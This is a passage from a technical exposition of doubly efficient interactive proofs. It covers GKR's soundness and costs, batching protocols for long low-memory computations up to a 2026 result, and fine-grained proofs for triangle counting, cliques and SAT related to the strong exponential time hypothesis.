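If q is the correct polynomial for the line, then q(0) and q(1) are correct too, so the verifier finishes the sumcheck with the true value of the summed polynomial. The prover has then passed an ordinary sumcheck with a false claim, which happens with probability at most 4s/|F| for 2s variables and degree 2. If q is not the correct polynomial, the new claim is true only if q agrees with the correct one at the random t. Both have degree at most s, so this happens with probability at most s/|F|. The two cases together have probability at most 5s/|F|.

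The verifier checks the last claim directly against the input and accepts only if it is true. If the first claim was false and the verifier accepts, the reduction at some layer must have replaced a false claim with a true one. There are D layers, so this happens with probability at most 5Ds/|F|, whatever strategy the prover uses.

For the small example, counting the variables in each layer exactly gives a bound of 15/101, or about 15 percent. With 64 layers of 2²⁴ gates each and a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the bound is below 10⁻¹⁴. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the bound 7mDδ/|F| for their more general version, where each label has m coordinates and δ is the highest degree of the wiring polynomials in any variable.

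Practical systems often remove the interaction by using a hash function to generate the verifier's challenges. The bound does not cover this method, and researchers have found attacks on some versions of GKR that use it.

### What depth costs

Each layer takes 2s rounds of sumcheck and one more round for the line. The prover sends three coefficients in each sumcheck round and s + 1 coefficients for q, or 7s + 1 field elements per layer in total. Up to constant factors, a circuit of size S requires D·log S rounds and D·log S field elements of communication, and the verifier performs n + D·log S field operations, plus the time to evaluate the wiring polynomials. Thaler gives the verifier's time for GKR in general as n plus D times a power of log S.

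The table compares three circuits that each have 2³⁰ gates, or about a billion, in different shapes. With 8 bytes per field element, the prover's messages have the following lengths:

| Layers | Gates per layer | Rounds | Field elements sent by the prover | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16,777,216 | 3,136 | 10,816 | 87 kilobytes |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 22 million | 74 million | 600 megabytes |
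| 67,108,864 | 16 | 604 million | 1.9 billion | 16 gigabytes |

For the shallow circuit, the verifier saves almost all the work of evaluating it. If the input has a million entries, the verifier spends most of its time on the final check of the input. For the deepest circuit, the verifier would receive nearly two field elements per gate, so it would do less work by evaluating the circuit itself.

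GKR is therefore most useful for computations that parallel processors can speed up greatly. The class NC consists of problems with polynomial-size circuits whose depth is at most a power of log n. When these circuits also have a sufficiently simple description, the GKR verifier needs only n times a power of log n steps, and the prover needs polynomial time. According to Vasudevan, NC contains a significant fraction of the interesting problems with polynomial-time algorithms. Matrix multiplication is one example.

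The bound on the prover's time is loose. Thaler estimates that the original protocol's prover takes time on the order of S⁴, and that a straightforward prover for the simplified equation takes S³. For a circuit with a billion gates, even S³ is about 10²⁷ steps. GKR became practical only after later work reduced the prover's time to nearly linear in S.

On deep circuits, GKR can still reduce the verifier's memory use, because the verifier only has to store the current layer, point and value. Goldwasser and colleagues use this to show that every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm has an interactive proof in which the verifier makes all its coins public, runs in polynomial time and uses only O(log n) bits of memory. Earlier work had achieved this only for problems in NC, with provers that needed more than polynomial time.

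If a label consisted of log S separate bits, the verifier's random point would contain log S field elements, which is too long for this result. This is one reason the original protocol allows each coordinate more than two values. A label then needs fewer coordinates, so a random point fits into O(log S) bits.

### Evaluating the wiring without reading the circuit

The verifier still has to evaluate the wiring polynomials at one random point per layer. The direct method sums one term per gate in the layer. Over the whole circuit this takes at least S steps, no fewer than computing the output without a prover.

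If the wiring follows a regular pattern, there is a shortcut. Suppose a layer has 2ˢ multiplication gates, and the gate with label a multiplies the two gates whose labels are a followed by 0 and a followed by 1. The wiring polynomial is then

M(z, b, c) = (1 − bₛ₊₁)·cₛ₊₁·Π [zⱼbⱼcⱼ + (1 − zⱼ)(1 − bⱼ)(1 − cⱼ)]

where the product runs over j from 1 to s. On 0/1 labels, each bracket checks that the three labels agree in one bit, and the factors in front check the last bits of b and c. The polynomial M₁ in the example is the case s = 1. For a layer of a million gates, the formula has 20 brackets, while the direct method would add a million terms. Thaler says that most circuits with some repeated structure allow a shortcut of this kind, including standard circuits for matrix multiplication, pattern matching and the fast Fourier transform, but that no clean description of all such circuits seems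 to exist.

The general theorem covers log-space uniform circuits, in which an algorithm with only O(log S) bits of memory can take any gate's label and output the gate's type and the labels of its children. A short program can therefore describe even a circuit with a billion gates. But the verifier needs to evaluate the wiring polynomials at random points of the field, and the program gives the wiring only for actual gates.

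Goldwasser and colleagues solve this in two stages. They start with computations that need only O(log n) bits of memory. A circuit can check such a computation by repeatedly squaring the matrix of configurations, as Cook's prover does. Some gates in this circuit have labels made of three configurations (u, v, w) and multiply the matrix entries for (u, w) and (w, v). Deciding whether three gates are connected mostly requires comparing parts of their labels, which a very small formula can do. Arithmetization turns this formula into a wiring polynomial that the verifier can evaluate in time polynomial in log n. This polynomial has a higher degree than the multilinear extension, so the original protocol needs the more general equation.

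The second stage handles any other log-space uniform circuit. Evaluating its wiring polynomial at a given point takes only O(log S) bits of memory, so the prover can send the value and prove it correct with the protocol from the first stage. The input to this smaller proof is a point that takes only O(log S) bits to write down, so the verifier does little extra work. There are at most 2D such proofs. The verifier repeats each one until its error is at most 1/(200D), so the chance that it accepts even one false value is at most 1 in 100.

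Goldreich avoids these additional proofs by applying GKR to a different circuit, which first constructs the original circuit from its short description and then evaluates it. This larger circuit is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate its wiring polynomials directly. The change multiplies the number of rounds by about log n.

If a circuit has no short description, the verifier must read all of it at least once. The points at which the verifier needs the wiring polynomials depend only on its own coins, not on the input or the prover's answers. It can therefore toss its coins in advance, read the circuit once, and store the wiring values it will need. When the input arrives, it can check the output quickly. It can use the stored values only once, because the prover learns the coins behind them during the proof. If the circuit consists of many copies of a smaller circuit, each run on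 separate data, the verifier has to read only one copy.

The theorem does not cover every circuit that a polynomial-time program can describe. Jin notes that nobody knows how to give the verifier quick access to the wiring of such circuits in general.

### One point of the input's extension

The verifier uses the input only in its last step. Before that, GKR reduces the claim that the circuit outputs y on input x to the claim that the extension of x has value v at a point z. The verifier's coins alone determine z, which is uniformly random. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues includes a version for a verifier that can look up one value of the input's extension. This verifier runs in time polynomial in D and log S, which for a shallow circuit can be far less than the time needed to read the input.

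This makes GKR a useful component of other protocols, because the verifier doesn't need the whole input if it can reliably get one value of the input's extension some other way. For instance, it can toss its coins and compute z before the data arrive. The extension's value at z is a weighted sum of the input's entries, so the verifier can add each entry's contribution as it comes in and then discard the entry. At the end it holds a single field element, which it uses to check the prover's last claim. It has to keep the coins secret until the data are complete, since a prover who knew z could look for a different input with the same value there.

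Goldwasser and colleagues describe two later lines of work on inputs too long for the verifier. In memory delegation, the client processes its data once, leaves it with the server, and can then check many computations on it without rereading it. The guarantee holds only against provers with bounded computing power. Interactive proofs of proximity, which Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson built for NC on top of GKR, need no preprocessing or cryptography. Because their verifier reads only a few positions of the input, it is required to reject only inputs that are far from every valid one.

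## Proofs for long computations that use little memory

The GKR verifier does some work for every layer of a circuit, so it saves nothing on a computation that must proceed one step after another. We can directly turn a program that runs for T steps and uses S bits of memory into a circuit by computing each configuration from the one before. (From here on, S stands for memory, not the number of gates.) That circuit has depth about T, so verifying it takes at least about as much work as running the program.

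Repeatedly squaring the matrix of configurations gives a much shallower circuit, but the matrix has 2^S rows, where S is the memory the program uses. According to Chen and colleagues, running GKR on this circuit takes the prover 2^O(S) time and the verifier about n plus a polynomial in S. This is doubly efficient when S is proportional to log n, but if the program uses much more memory, the matrix can be far too large for the prover.

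### Cutting the computation into pieces

The prover can instead send the program's configurations after T/λ steps, 2T/λ steps and so on, which splits one claim about T steps into λ claims about T/λ steps each. For a trillion steps and λ = 1,000, the prover sends 999 configurations, and each of the 1,000 new claims covers a billion steps.

Checking the new claims one by one would still take a trillion steps, so the cut helps only if the verifier can check them all with much less work. Batching is meant to make this possible. The parties can then cut the shorter computations again, until the pieces are short enough to check directly. Goldreich calls this approach "cut-and-batch".

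Batching is already possible with the classical protocols. A machine can decide whether k statements are all true by checking them one at a time, using only about log k more bits of memory than it needs for one. In Goldreich's example, the verifier's time is proportional to S⁴ for one statement and to (S + log k)⁴ for k statements. With S = 1,000, verifying a million statements takes about 8 percent longer than verifying one. However, the prover is the extremely slow one from IP = PSPACE.

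The difficulty for a fast prover is again that a single false claim is enough to cheat, and a small random sample would probably miss it. But if 1,000 claims out of a million were false, a sample of 5,000 would contain at least one of them with probability above 99 percent. Batching protocols therefore first force a cheating prover to be wrong about many claims, and then take a sample.

### Checksums

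Suppose the proofs of the k claims form the rows of a table. The table is too long to send, so the prover sends a short checksum of each column. For a column a₁, …, aₖ of field elements, the checksum could be the two sums Σaᵢ and Σi·aᵢ. Two different columns with the same checksums must differ in at least three rows. If they differed only in rows i and j, by the amounts e and f, then e + f = 0 and i·e + j·f = 0. This gives (i − j)·e = 0, so e and f would both be zero and the columns would be the same.

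If the true column is 2, 5, 7, 1, its checksums are 15 and 37. A prover that sends 16 and 40 instead has in effect chosen 2, 5, 8, 1, the only column with those checksums that differs from the true one in a single row. If the prover sends 16 and 47, every column with those checksums differs from the true one in at least two rows. So a prover that sends wrong checksums either commits itself to one particular wrong column or has to be wrong in at least two rows.

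The 2d sums Σiʲ·aᵢ, for j from 0 to 2d − 1, extend this from one row to d rows. Among the columns that differ from the true one in at most d entries, at most one has the given checksums. For d = 1,000, a column of a million entries needs only 2,000 sums.

### Batching claims with unique certificates

Goldreich first explains batching for k statements that each have at most one valid certificate. The prover encodes each certificate in a redundant format like the one in Kilian's argument, so that the verifier can test it by reading a few random positions. The encoded certificates form a table with k rows and c columns. The protocol has three steps:

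1. The prover sends the checksums of all c columns.
2. The verifier picks a few columns at random, and the prover sends them in full. The verifier compares them with the checksums and uses the entries in each row to test that row's certificate.
3. The verifier picks a few times k/d rows at random, and the prover sends them in full. The verifier checks that each row encodes a valid certificate and agrees with the columns from step 2.

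Suppose one of the statements is false. If the columns in step 2 differ from the true ones in more than d rows, the verifier will probably pick one of these rows in step 3. The prover cannot defend its entries in that row, because the only valid certificate for the row has different entries. If the columns differ from the true ones in at most d rows, the checksums determined them before the verifier chose which columns to read. The prover therefore could not adapt its answers to that choice, and the test in step 2 will probably reject the false statement.

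With d = √k, the prover sends about √k·c + k symbols, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas sending all the encoded certificates would take k·c. For 10,000 statements and a million columns, that is about 100 times fewer symbols. The parties can reduce communication further by applying the protocol again to the rows in step 3 instead of sending them.

The argument fails for statements with several certificates, because a prover could depart from any particular table in many rows and the verifier would still find only valid certificates in step 3. Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* that this limitation is hard to avoid. A 2024 result shows that any NP problem with sufficiently efficient batching has a proof system that hides which of several certificates the prover used, even from an unbounded verifier. It seems unlikely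 that all NP problems have such proof systems.

### Unambiguous proofs and the 2016 theorem

Even the pieces of a long computation are too long to have certificates that a verifier could read. The prover proves them interactively instead, so batching these proofs requires a version of uniqueness for interactive proofs. An interactive proof is *unambiguous* if, at every point, at most one message from the prover can still lead the verifier to accept with probability above 1/2, even when the claim is true. Sumcheck has this property over a large enough field, because only one polynomial is correct in each round and the verifier will probably reject if the prover sends any other.

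To batch k unambiguous proofs, the parties run them in parallel with the same random challenges, and in each round the prover sends only checksums of its k messages. Afterwards the verifier reads some columns and rows, as before. But by then the prover knows all the challenges, so it can easily write an acceptable proof of a false claim. The verifier therefore cannot check a row just by reading it, and has to return to each round of that row's proof and continue from there with fresh challenges. If the prover departed from the one correct message in some round, the continuation from that round will probably fail.

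Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum used this kind of batching in 2016 to prove a general theorem. Goldreich's *Overview of the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of RRR* states a version that covers every problem a program can solve in polynomial time with at most n^0.499 bits of memory on an n-bit input, which is 986 bits when n is a million. The proof has a constant number of rounds, the prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier's time is n times a power of log n.

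The exponent 0.499 comes from a more detailed bound. For any constant δ > 0, the verifier takes near-linear time plus S²·n^δ steps, and the number of rounds is roughly exponential in 1/δ. With S = n^0.4, the verifier runs in near-linear time when δ = 0.2. With S = n^0.499, S² is n^0.998, so δ can be at most 0.002, and the bound on the number of rounds is exponential in about 500, which is constant but far too large to carry out in practice.

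The 2016 protocol handles deep computations only if they need little memory, while GKR handles shallow circuits even if they need a lot, so neither result implies the other.

### Why repeated batching runs out

With polynomial memory and a verifier that can take any polynomial number of steps, the 2016 protocol handles computations slightly beyond polynomial time, with T up to n^((log n)^δ), for a constant δ that Berger and colleagues describe as much smaller than 1/2. They extended this range by making the batching more efficient. In the 2016 version, the prover sends whole columns, which requires sending at least k symbols, and the continuations make the conversations longer each time. In the version by Berger and colleagues, the prover instead uses GKR to show that the hidden conversations match the checksums and would convince the verifier. They also count the continuations as additional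 conversations of the original length, so a slightly larger reduction in the number of rows offsets them.

Batching k proofs of ℓ rounds each multiplies the number of rounds by a power of log k and the message length by ℓ times a power of log k. After L levels of cutting and batching, the number of rounds grows to (log n)^O(L), so the messages grow by a factor of (log n)^O(L²). This factor is polynomial in n as long as L is at most a constant times √(log n/log log n). Each level can lengthen the computation by a factor polynomial in n, so the protocol can handle computations of length T = n^O(√(log n/log log n)).

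Even if much better batching only doubled the communication at each level, using the proof system below as a black box would limit the method to computations of T = n^O(log n) steps. The verifier has to read the λ configurations that the prover sends, so λ must be polynomial in n, and a computation of nᴸ steps needs about L levels. These levels would multiply the communication by 2ᴸ, which is polynomial in n only if L is at most proportional to log n. Going further would require proving k statements with only 1 + o(1) times the communication of proving one, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero. Chen and colleagues consider this difficult to achieve.

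### Proofs of proximity for tables

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reached n^O(log n) with a protocol that batches statements about the program itself rather than interactive proofs. Each statement is that the program goes from one given configuration to another in T steps. The protocol relies on an interactive proof of proximity to select a few rows of a large table.

In general, such a proof checks whether an input has some property that a shallow circuit can test. If more than d positions would have to change for the input to have the property, the verifier will probably reject after reading about a 1/d fraction of the positions. The communication is roughly proportional to d. Berger and colleagues adapted an earlier protocol of this kind to tables. In their version, d is measured in rows instead of positions, and the verifier reads about k/d whole rows.

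The parties first use GKR to turn the property into claims about the table's low-degree extension at random points. They then fold the table in half: the verifier shuffles the rows of the bottom half, and a random linear combination of the two halves becomes the new table. This halves the number of rows while keeping the number of bad rows about the same. Without the shuffle, bad rows in matching positions would be combined with each other, and the number of bad rows could halve too.

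For a table with 1,048,576 rows and d = 1,024, ten folds leave only 1,024 rows. Each is a combination of 1,024 original rows, and a large share of the folded rows are bad. The prover sends the folded rows, and the verifier checks that they satisfy the folded claims. If the original table was far from having the property, many of the rows the prover sends must be false. The verifier picks a few at random and compares each with the 1,024 original rows behind it.

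### The 2026 protocol

Let Batch(T, k) be the protocol for k statements about T steps each. The parties want to run Batch(T, 1). To carry out Batch(T, k), they consider a table with one row per statement. Each row contains the starting configuration, the configurations after every T/λ steps, and the final configuration. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The prover sends checksums of every column. Their total length is about d·λ·S, which hardly depends on k.
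2. Each pair of neighboring configurations in a row gives a statement about T/λ steps, so the table contains kλ shorter statements. The parties run Batch(T/λ, kλ) on them. The verifier does not have the table, so this call ends with a simple test that the table should pass. If any of the shorter statements is false, the table will probably fail it.
3. The parties run a proof of proximity for the property that the table matches the checksums and passes the test. Its result is a list of about k/d rows and a new test for them.
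4. The parties run Batch(T, k/d) on the statements in the selected rows. This call also checks that the configurations in those rows pass the new test.

The recursion ends when T is small, because a shallow circuit can then check all k statements at once, so the parties can use GKR. When k is small but T is not, the prover sends the whole table, and the parties need only the recursive call on shorter computations.

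To see why this is sound, suppose at least one of the k statements is false. Let M be the true table, whose rows contain the configurations the program actually passes through from each start. M is well defined even for false statements, because a deterministic program has only one possible run from any configuration. This uniqueness takes the place of unambiguous proofs, and the verifier needs no continuations with fresh challenges.

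If no table within d rows of M matches the checksums, M is far from having the property in step 3, and the selected rows will probably fail the new test.

Otherwise some table M′ within d rows of M matches the checksums. The checksums guarantee that there is only one such table, so the prover has committed to M′ before it sees the verifier's choices in step 2. The verifier makes sure that the first and last columns of M′ agree with the original statements. If all the shorter statements in M′ were true, the program would get from each start to the claimed end, and every original statement would be true. Since at least one is false, M′ contains a false shorter statement and will probably fail the test from step 2. Every other table that matches the checksums differs from M in more than d rows, so if M′ fails, M is again far from having the property and the selected rows will probably fail.

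In both cases, a single false statement leads to a table in which more than d rows would have to change. The call in step 4 then has to detect a false claim about far fewer rows.

### The verifier's running time

Let V(T, k) be the verifier's time for Batch(T, k). For simplicity, set d = λ and ignore constants in the number of selected rows. Then

V(T, k) = V(T/λ, kλ) + V(T, k/λ) + (a polynomial in λ and S)

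where the second term is missing if k = 1. Write T = λⁱ and k = λʲ. The call in step 2 lowers i by one and raises j by one, and the call in step 4 lowers j by one. The recursion starts at i = ρ and j = 0, where ρ = log T/log λ, and it ends when i reaches 0.

Any chain of calls from the start to an end therefore contains exactly ρ calls to shorter computations. Calls to fewer statements cannot outnumber calls to shorter computations at any point in the chain, because j would become negative. The number of such chains is the Catalan number C(2ρ, ρ)/(ρ + 1), which is less than 4^ρ. Here C(2ρ, ρ) is the number of ways to choose ρ things out of 2ρ. There are two chains for ρ = 2 and 16,796 for ρ = 10.

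The verifier's total time is thus at most about 4^ρ, or 2^(2·log T/log λ), times a polynomial in λ and S. A larger λ reduces the number of calls but makes each one slower. The two effects balance at λ = 2^√(log T), where both factors that depend on T are 2^O(√(log T)).

The dependence on S comes from the proof of proximity. Its verifier's running time includes the length of a row multiplied by the length of the property's description, which contains the checksums. Both lengths are proportional to S, so the verifier's total time is 2^O(√(log T))·S², ignoring factors that depend on the soundness error and log S.

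If T = n^(log n), then 2^√(log T) = n, so the verifier's time is polynomial in n if S is also polynomial in n. For example, when n = 1,024, log n is 10 and T is 2¹⁰⁰. The square root of 100 is 10, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which equals n.

The honest prover takes time polynomial in T, but a machine that does a billion steps per second would need 40 trillion years to run 2¹⁰⁰ steps. For more realistic running times, the constants are too large. The protocol selects rows only when there are at least d² statements, and for a trillion-step computation the paper's formula makes d larger than a million. There would never be enough statements, so the prover would send much of the computation to the verifier. The result is about which computations have doubly efficient proofs in principle.

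The table compares the three protocols for programs with polynomial memory and verifiers that run in polynomial time:

| Protocol | Range of T | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) | n^((log n)^δ) for a small constant δ | constant when T is polynomial in n |
| Berger and colleagues (2025) | n^O(√(log n/log log n)) | 2^O(√(log n·log log n)) at the end of the range |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | n^O(log n) | 2^O(√(log T)), which is polynomial in n at the end of the range |

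Ignoring the constants hidden by the O, the 2025 protocol handles computations of about 2¹⁷ steps for n = 1,024, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for the 2026 protocol. Only the 2016 protocol has a constant number of rounds. As Cook states it, the verifier takes about n + T^O(δ)·S² steps and there are (1/δ)^O(1/δ) rounds. If T grows faster than every polynomial, δ must shrink to keep the verifier's time polynomial, so the number of rounds grows.

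The 2016 protocol is also still better for polynomial-time programs that use little memory. The 2026 protocol includes the input in the starting configuration, so S is at least n and the bound on the verifier's time is at least n².

### Faster verifiers with slower provers

Cook's protocol, which squares the matrix of configurations, has a much faster verifier. The verifier takes about n + S·log T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the prover takes 2^O(S) steps. The verifier's dependence on S is close to the best possible, because any problem with an interactive proof whose verifier takes t steps can be solved with memory proportional to t.

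Cook's prover runs in time polynomial in T only if the program runs for nearly as long as its memory allows. For example, with S = √n and T = 2^√n, Cook's protocol is doubly efficient and its verifier takes near-linear time, whereas the 2026 bound would give a verifier time of 2^O(n^(1/4)), which is more than polynomial. But if a program runs for 2^√n steps and needs n bits of memory, Cook's prover takes 2^O(n) steps, far more than any polynomial in T. In that case, neither protocol is doubly efficient with a polynomial-time verifier.

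*Efficient Interactive Proofs for Non-Deterministic Bounded Space* (Cook and Rothblum, 2023) extends the matrix method to nondeterministic programs, which may have several possible next steps and accept if any sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Cook notes that the 2016 protocol does not work for such programs. Converting the program into a deterministic one first would raise the prover's time from 2^O(S) to 2^O(S²), because the standard conversion squares the memory.

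Matrix squaring causes a problem here because the entries count the paths between two configurations, and a nonzero count can equal zero in a finite field. In a field with 101 elements, for example, a program with exactly 101 accepting paths would appear to have none. Cook's earlier solution used a randomly chosen larger prime, which made the verifier slower. Cook and Rothblum replace the sum in each matrix entry with an OR, which is 1 if at least one path exists.

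An exact polynomial for a large OR would have a very high degree, so the protocol uses random subsets of the terms instead. If at least one term is 1, a random subset contains an odd number of 1s with probability 1/2. If all terms are 0, the number of 1s is always even. Testing S random subsets therefore gives the wrong answer with probability about 2⁻ˢ. Choosing the subsets independently would take too many random bits, so the verifier generates them from a random walk on a graph, which needs only O(S) bits. If the subsets give a wrong value somewhere, the prover can identify that value and prove it is wrong, so the verifier still accepts every true claim.

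The resulting verifier takes about n + S·log T steps, as in the deterministic case. For nondeterministic programs with O(log n) bits of memory, the prover runs in polynomial time and the proof is doubly efficient. Such programs can decide, for example, whether a directed graph has a path from one given point to another. Ignoring smaller factors, the parties exchange about (log n)² bits, while GKR would need about (log n)³.

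## Proofs that verify specific problems faster than solving them

By definition, the honest prover in a doubly efficient proof may take far longer than solving the problem requires, as long as the increase is polynomial. Fine-grained complexity, the study of the exact exponents in running times, leads to a stricter question. If the best known algorithm takes n^c steps, how far below c can the verifier's exponent go, and how little work can the prover do beyond solving the problem? In proofs designed for a specific problem, the prover often does almost no extra work.

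### Triangles and matrix products

Suppose a client wants to count the triangles in a graph with n vertices and m edges. A triangle is a set of three vertices with an edge between each pair. Let A(x, y) be 1 if there is an edge between x and y, and 0 otherwise. The sum of A(x, y)·A(y, z)·A(x, z) over all vertices x, y and z is six times the number of triangles, because it counts each triangle once for each order of its vertices.

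To apply sumcheck, we write each vertex as a string of log n bits and replace A with its multilinear extension. The polynomial being summed then has 3 log n variables and degree 2 in each. After 3 log n rounds, the verifier evaluates the extension at three points. Only edges contribute to the extension's value, so this takes about m steps, or n² for a dense graph, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,024 vertices and a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the prover sends 720 bytes and the soundness error is below 10⁻¹⁶.

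Computing the sum term by term would take the prover n³ steps. The fastest known algorithms for dense graphs compute the matrix A², whose entry at (x, y) is the number of common neighbors of x and y. This takes n^ω steps, where ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most about 2.37. The prover can also use A². If sumcheck handles the bits of x and y first, the inner sum over z is the extension of A² at (x, y), so the prover can compute its messages from the tables of A and A². Each round halves both tables, and all the messages together take about n² steps.

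The last log n rounds, which deal with z, form a proof for matrix multiplication on their own. To check that AB = C, the verifier evaluates the extension of C at a random point, and the two parties run sumcheck on the sum that defines the product at that point.

Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C of two n × n matrices A and B without a proof. The client picks a random number r, forms the vector v = (1, r, r², …), and tests whether A(Bv) = Cv. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the server returns 51 in place of 50 and the client picks r = 10, then A(Bv) = (239, 543) but Cv = (239, 553). In general, if a row of C is wrong, the two sides differ in that row by a nonzero polynomial in r of degree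 at most n − 1, so the test misses the error for at most n − 1 values of r.

In *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud*, Dumas (2018) compares Freivalds' check with a general protocol by Thaler on matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. The client needed 2.89 seconds with Thaler's protocol and 0.01 seconds with Freivalds' check. The check extends to any algorithm that spends most of its time on matrix products. The server sends every intermediate product, and the client runs the same algorithm but checks the products instead of computing them.

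Freivalds' check requires the client to have the whole product. If the client used it to verify a triangle count, the server would have to send all n² entries of A², about a million numbers for a graph with 1,024 vertices. With sumcheck, the server sends only 90.

### Cliques and other local conditions

Goldreich presents two interactive proofs, developed with Guy Rothblum, that a graph has no clique of size t. The first extends the sum for triangles to t vertices, with one factor for each pair, and the sum is zero exactly when the graph has no clique of size t. The verifier still takes about m steps for constant t, while the prover takes about nᵗ. For t = 5 and 1,024 vertices, the prover sends 250 field elements in 50 rounds.

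The same method applies to any *locally characterizable* set of inputs. An input x of length n belongs to such a set exactly when it satisfies all of n^c conditions, for some constant c. Each condition can depend on at most a power of log n positions of x. Formulas of size also at most a power of log n must compute which positions condition number w depends on and whether it holds. Graphs without a t-clique form such a set, with one condition for each choice of t vertices. Lists of integers in which no t entries add up to zero form another.

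The prover uses sumcheck to show that the number of violated conditions is zero. Arithmetization turns the formulas into polynomials, but at a random field point the position formulas no longer give actual positions in x, so the verifier uses the low-degree extension of x. The verifier takes near-linear time and the prover about n^(c+1) steps. GKR and the 2016 protocol for small memory also cover these sets, but they are much more complicated.

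The number of rounds is proportional to log n. Writing w in base h instead of binary divides that number by log h and multiplies the prover's and verifier's running times by about h. With h = n^0.1, for example, the number of rounds is constant and the verifier takes about n^1.1 steps.

### From cliques to smaller cliques

The fastest known algorithms count t-cliques in about n^(ωt/3) steps when t is a multiple of 3, far fewer than the nᵗ steps of the sumcheck prover. The prover in Goldreich and Rothblum's second proof comes closer to this speed. The proof reduces a claim about t-cliques to a claim about (t − 1)-cliques in the same graph, with weights on the vertices, and doesn't use sumcheck.

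To count triangles, let P(i) be the number of edges between neighbors of vertex i. Each triangle adds 1 to P at each of its three corners, so P(1) + … + P(n) is three times the number of triangles. To avoid checking n values separately, the protocol extends P to the whole field. For each vertex j, let fⱼ be the polynomial of degree at most n − 1 with fⱼ(i) = A(i, j) at every vertex i. Then P(z) is the sum of fⱼ(z)·fₖ(z) over all edges jk, which has degree at most 2(n − 1). The prover sends P. The verifier checks that its values at the vertices add up correctly, picks a random r, and computes P(r) for itself from the weights f₁(r), …, fₙ(r).

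Take a graph with vertices 1 to 4 and the edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, over the field with 101 elements. P has degree at most 6, so seven values determine it, and the prover sends 1, 1, 1, 0, 10, 0, 26 as its values at 1 to 7. The first four add up to 3, which means one triangle. If r = 8, these seven values imply that P(8) = 42. The weights at 8 are 87, 98, 85 and 17, and the verifier computes

87·98 + 87·85 + 98·85 + 85·17 = 25,696 = 42

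and accepts. A prover that claimed two triangles would have to send a different polynomial, which could agree with P at no more than 6 of the 101 points.

For larger cliques, the verifier cannot compute P(r) quickly, so its value becomes a new claim about (t − 1)-cliques, where each clique counts as the product of its vertices' weights. After t − 2 such reductions, only edges remain. The verifier takes about n² steps for constant t, and the prover about n^(1 + ω⌈(t−1)/3⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

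### One message and a few coins

In the triangle example, the prover sends a single message and the verifier then tosses its coins. This is called a *Merlin-Arthur proof*, where Merlin is the prover and Arthur is the verifier. The prover can publish the message once, and anyone can check it later with fresh coin tosses.

The triangle proof in effect evaluates one small formula, the sum of uⱼ·uₖ over all edges, on n different inputs, the rows of A. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, does the same for any arithmetic circuit of low degree. Suppose the circuit has v variables, s gates and degree d, and the client wants its outputs on K inputs, which would normally take K·s steps. The proof has three steps:

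1. The parties assign a field point to each input. For each variable, they take the polynomial of degree less than K that gives the variable's value in every input at that input's point.
2. Putting these polynomials into the circuit gives a polynomial R in one variable, of degree at most dK. Its values at the K points are the circuit's outputs. The prover sends R.
3. The verifier picks a random r, evaluates the variables' polynomials at r, runs the circuit once on the results, and compares the output with R(r). If they match, it computes all K outputs from R with a fast algorithm for evaluating a polynomial at many points.

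Ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier takes K·max(d, v) + s steps, so it pays for the circuit only once.

Williams counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables by splitting the variables into two halves. The circuit takes the first half as input and sums the arithmetized formula over all settings of the second half. It has about 2^(n/2) gates, ignoring polynomial factors, and the verifier needs its outputs on 2^(n/2) inputs. The proof's length and the verifier's time are therefore both about 2^(n/2). For 40 variables, that is about a million times a polynomial factor, compared with a trillion assignments. Both fall to about 2^(n/(c+1)) with c rounds of interaction, and ordinary sumcheck makes them polynomial with n rounds.

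Williams also applies the method to orthogonal vectors, the problem of finding, among n vectors of 0s and 1s, two that have no 1 in the same position. For vectors of length d, the verifier takes about n·d steps. Under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε)·2^o(d) steps for any ε > 0.

### What happens to the strong exponential time hypothesis

The proof for satisfying assignments settled a question about hypotheses that many lower bounds rely on. These hypotheses concern k-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with at most k variables each. The exponential time hypothesis is that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some ε > 0. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is that for every δ > 0, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−δ)n) steps, so for large k no algorithm is much faster than trying all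 2ⁿ assignments. SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

Russell Impagliazzo and others proposed similar hypotheses about proofs that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Under the nondeterministic version, NSETH, a deterministic verifier cannot check written proofs in much less than 2ⁿ time either. The Merlin-Arthur version extended this limit to verifiers that toss coins. Williams' proof can be checked in about 2^(n/2) time, far below 2ⁿ, which refutes the Merlin-Arthur version and the version for any constant number of rounds.

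SETH and NSETH have not been refuted. If NSETH holds, randomness saves the verifier an exponential factor in time here. Williams traces this saving to the simple task of deciding whether two circuits of size about N, each computing a polynomial of degree N in one variable, compute the same polynomial. Comparing the circuits at one random point settles this in about N steps, whereas the obvious deterministic method takes about N². A deterministic check in N^1.999 steps would refute NSETH, even if it needed a written proof.

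Lower bounds consistent with NSETH have been proved only for restricted kinds of written proof. Efremenko and Itsykson (2025), in *Strong ETH Holds for Bounded-Depth Resolution over Parities*, proved a 2^((1−ε)n) lower bound for a stronger proof system than earlier results covered. Long written proofs are also a practical problem. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, note that the largest certificates at recent solver competitions are starting to reach a terabyte, and propose an interactive proof instead.

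### Preparing the proof at no extra cost

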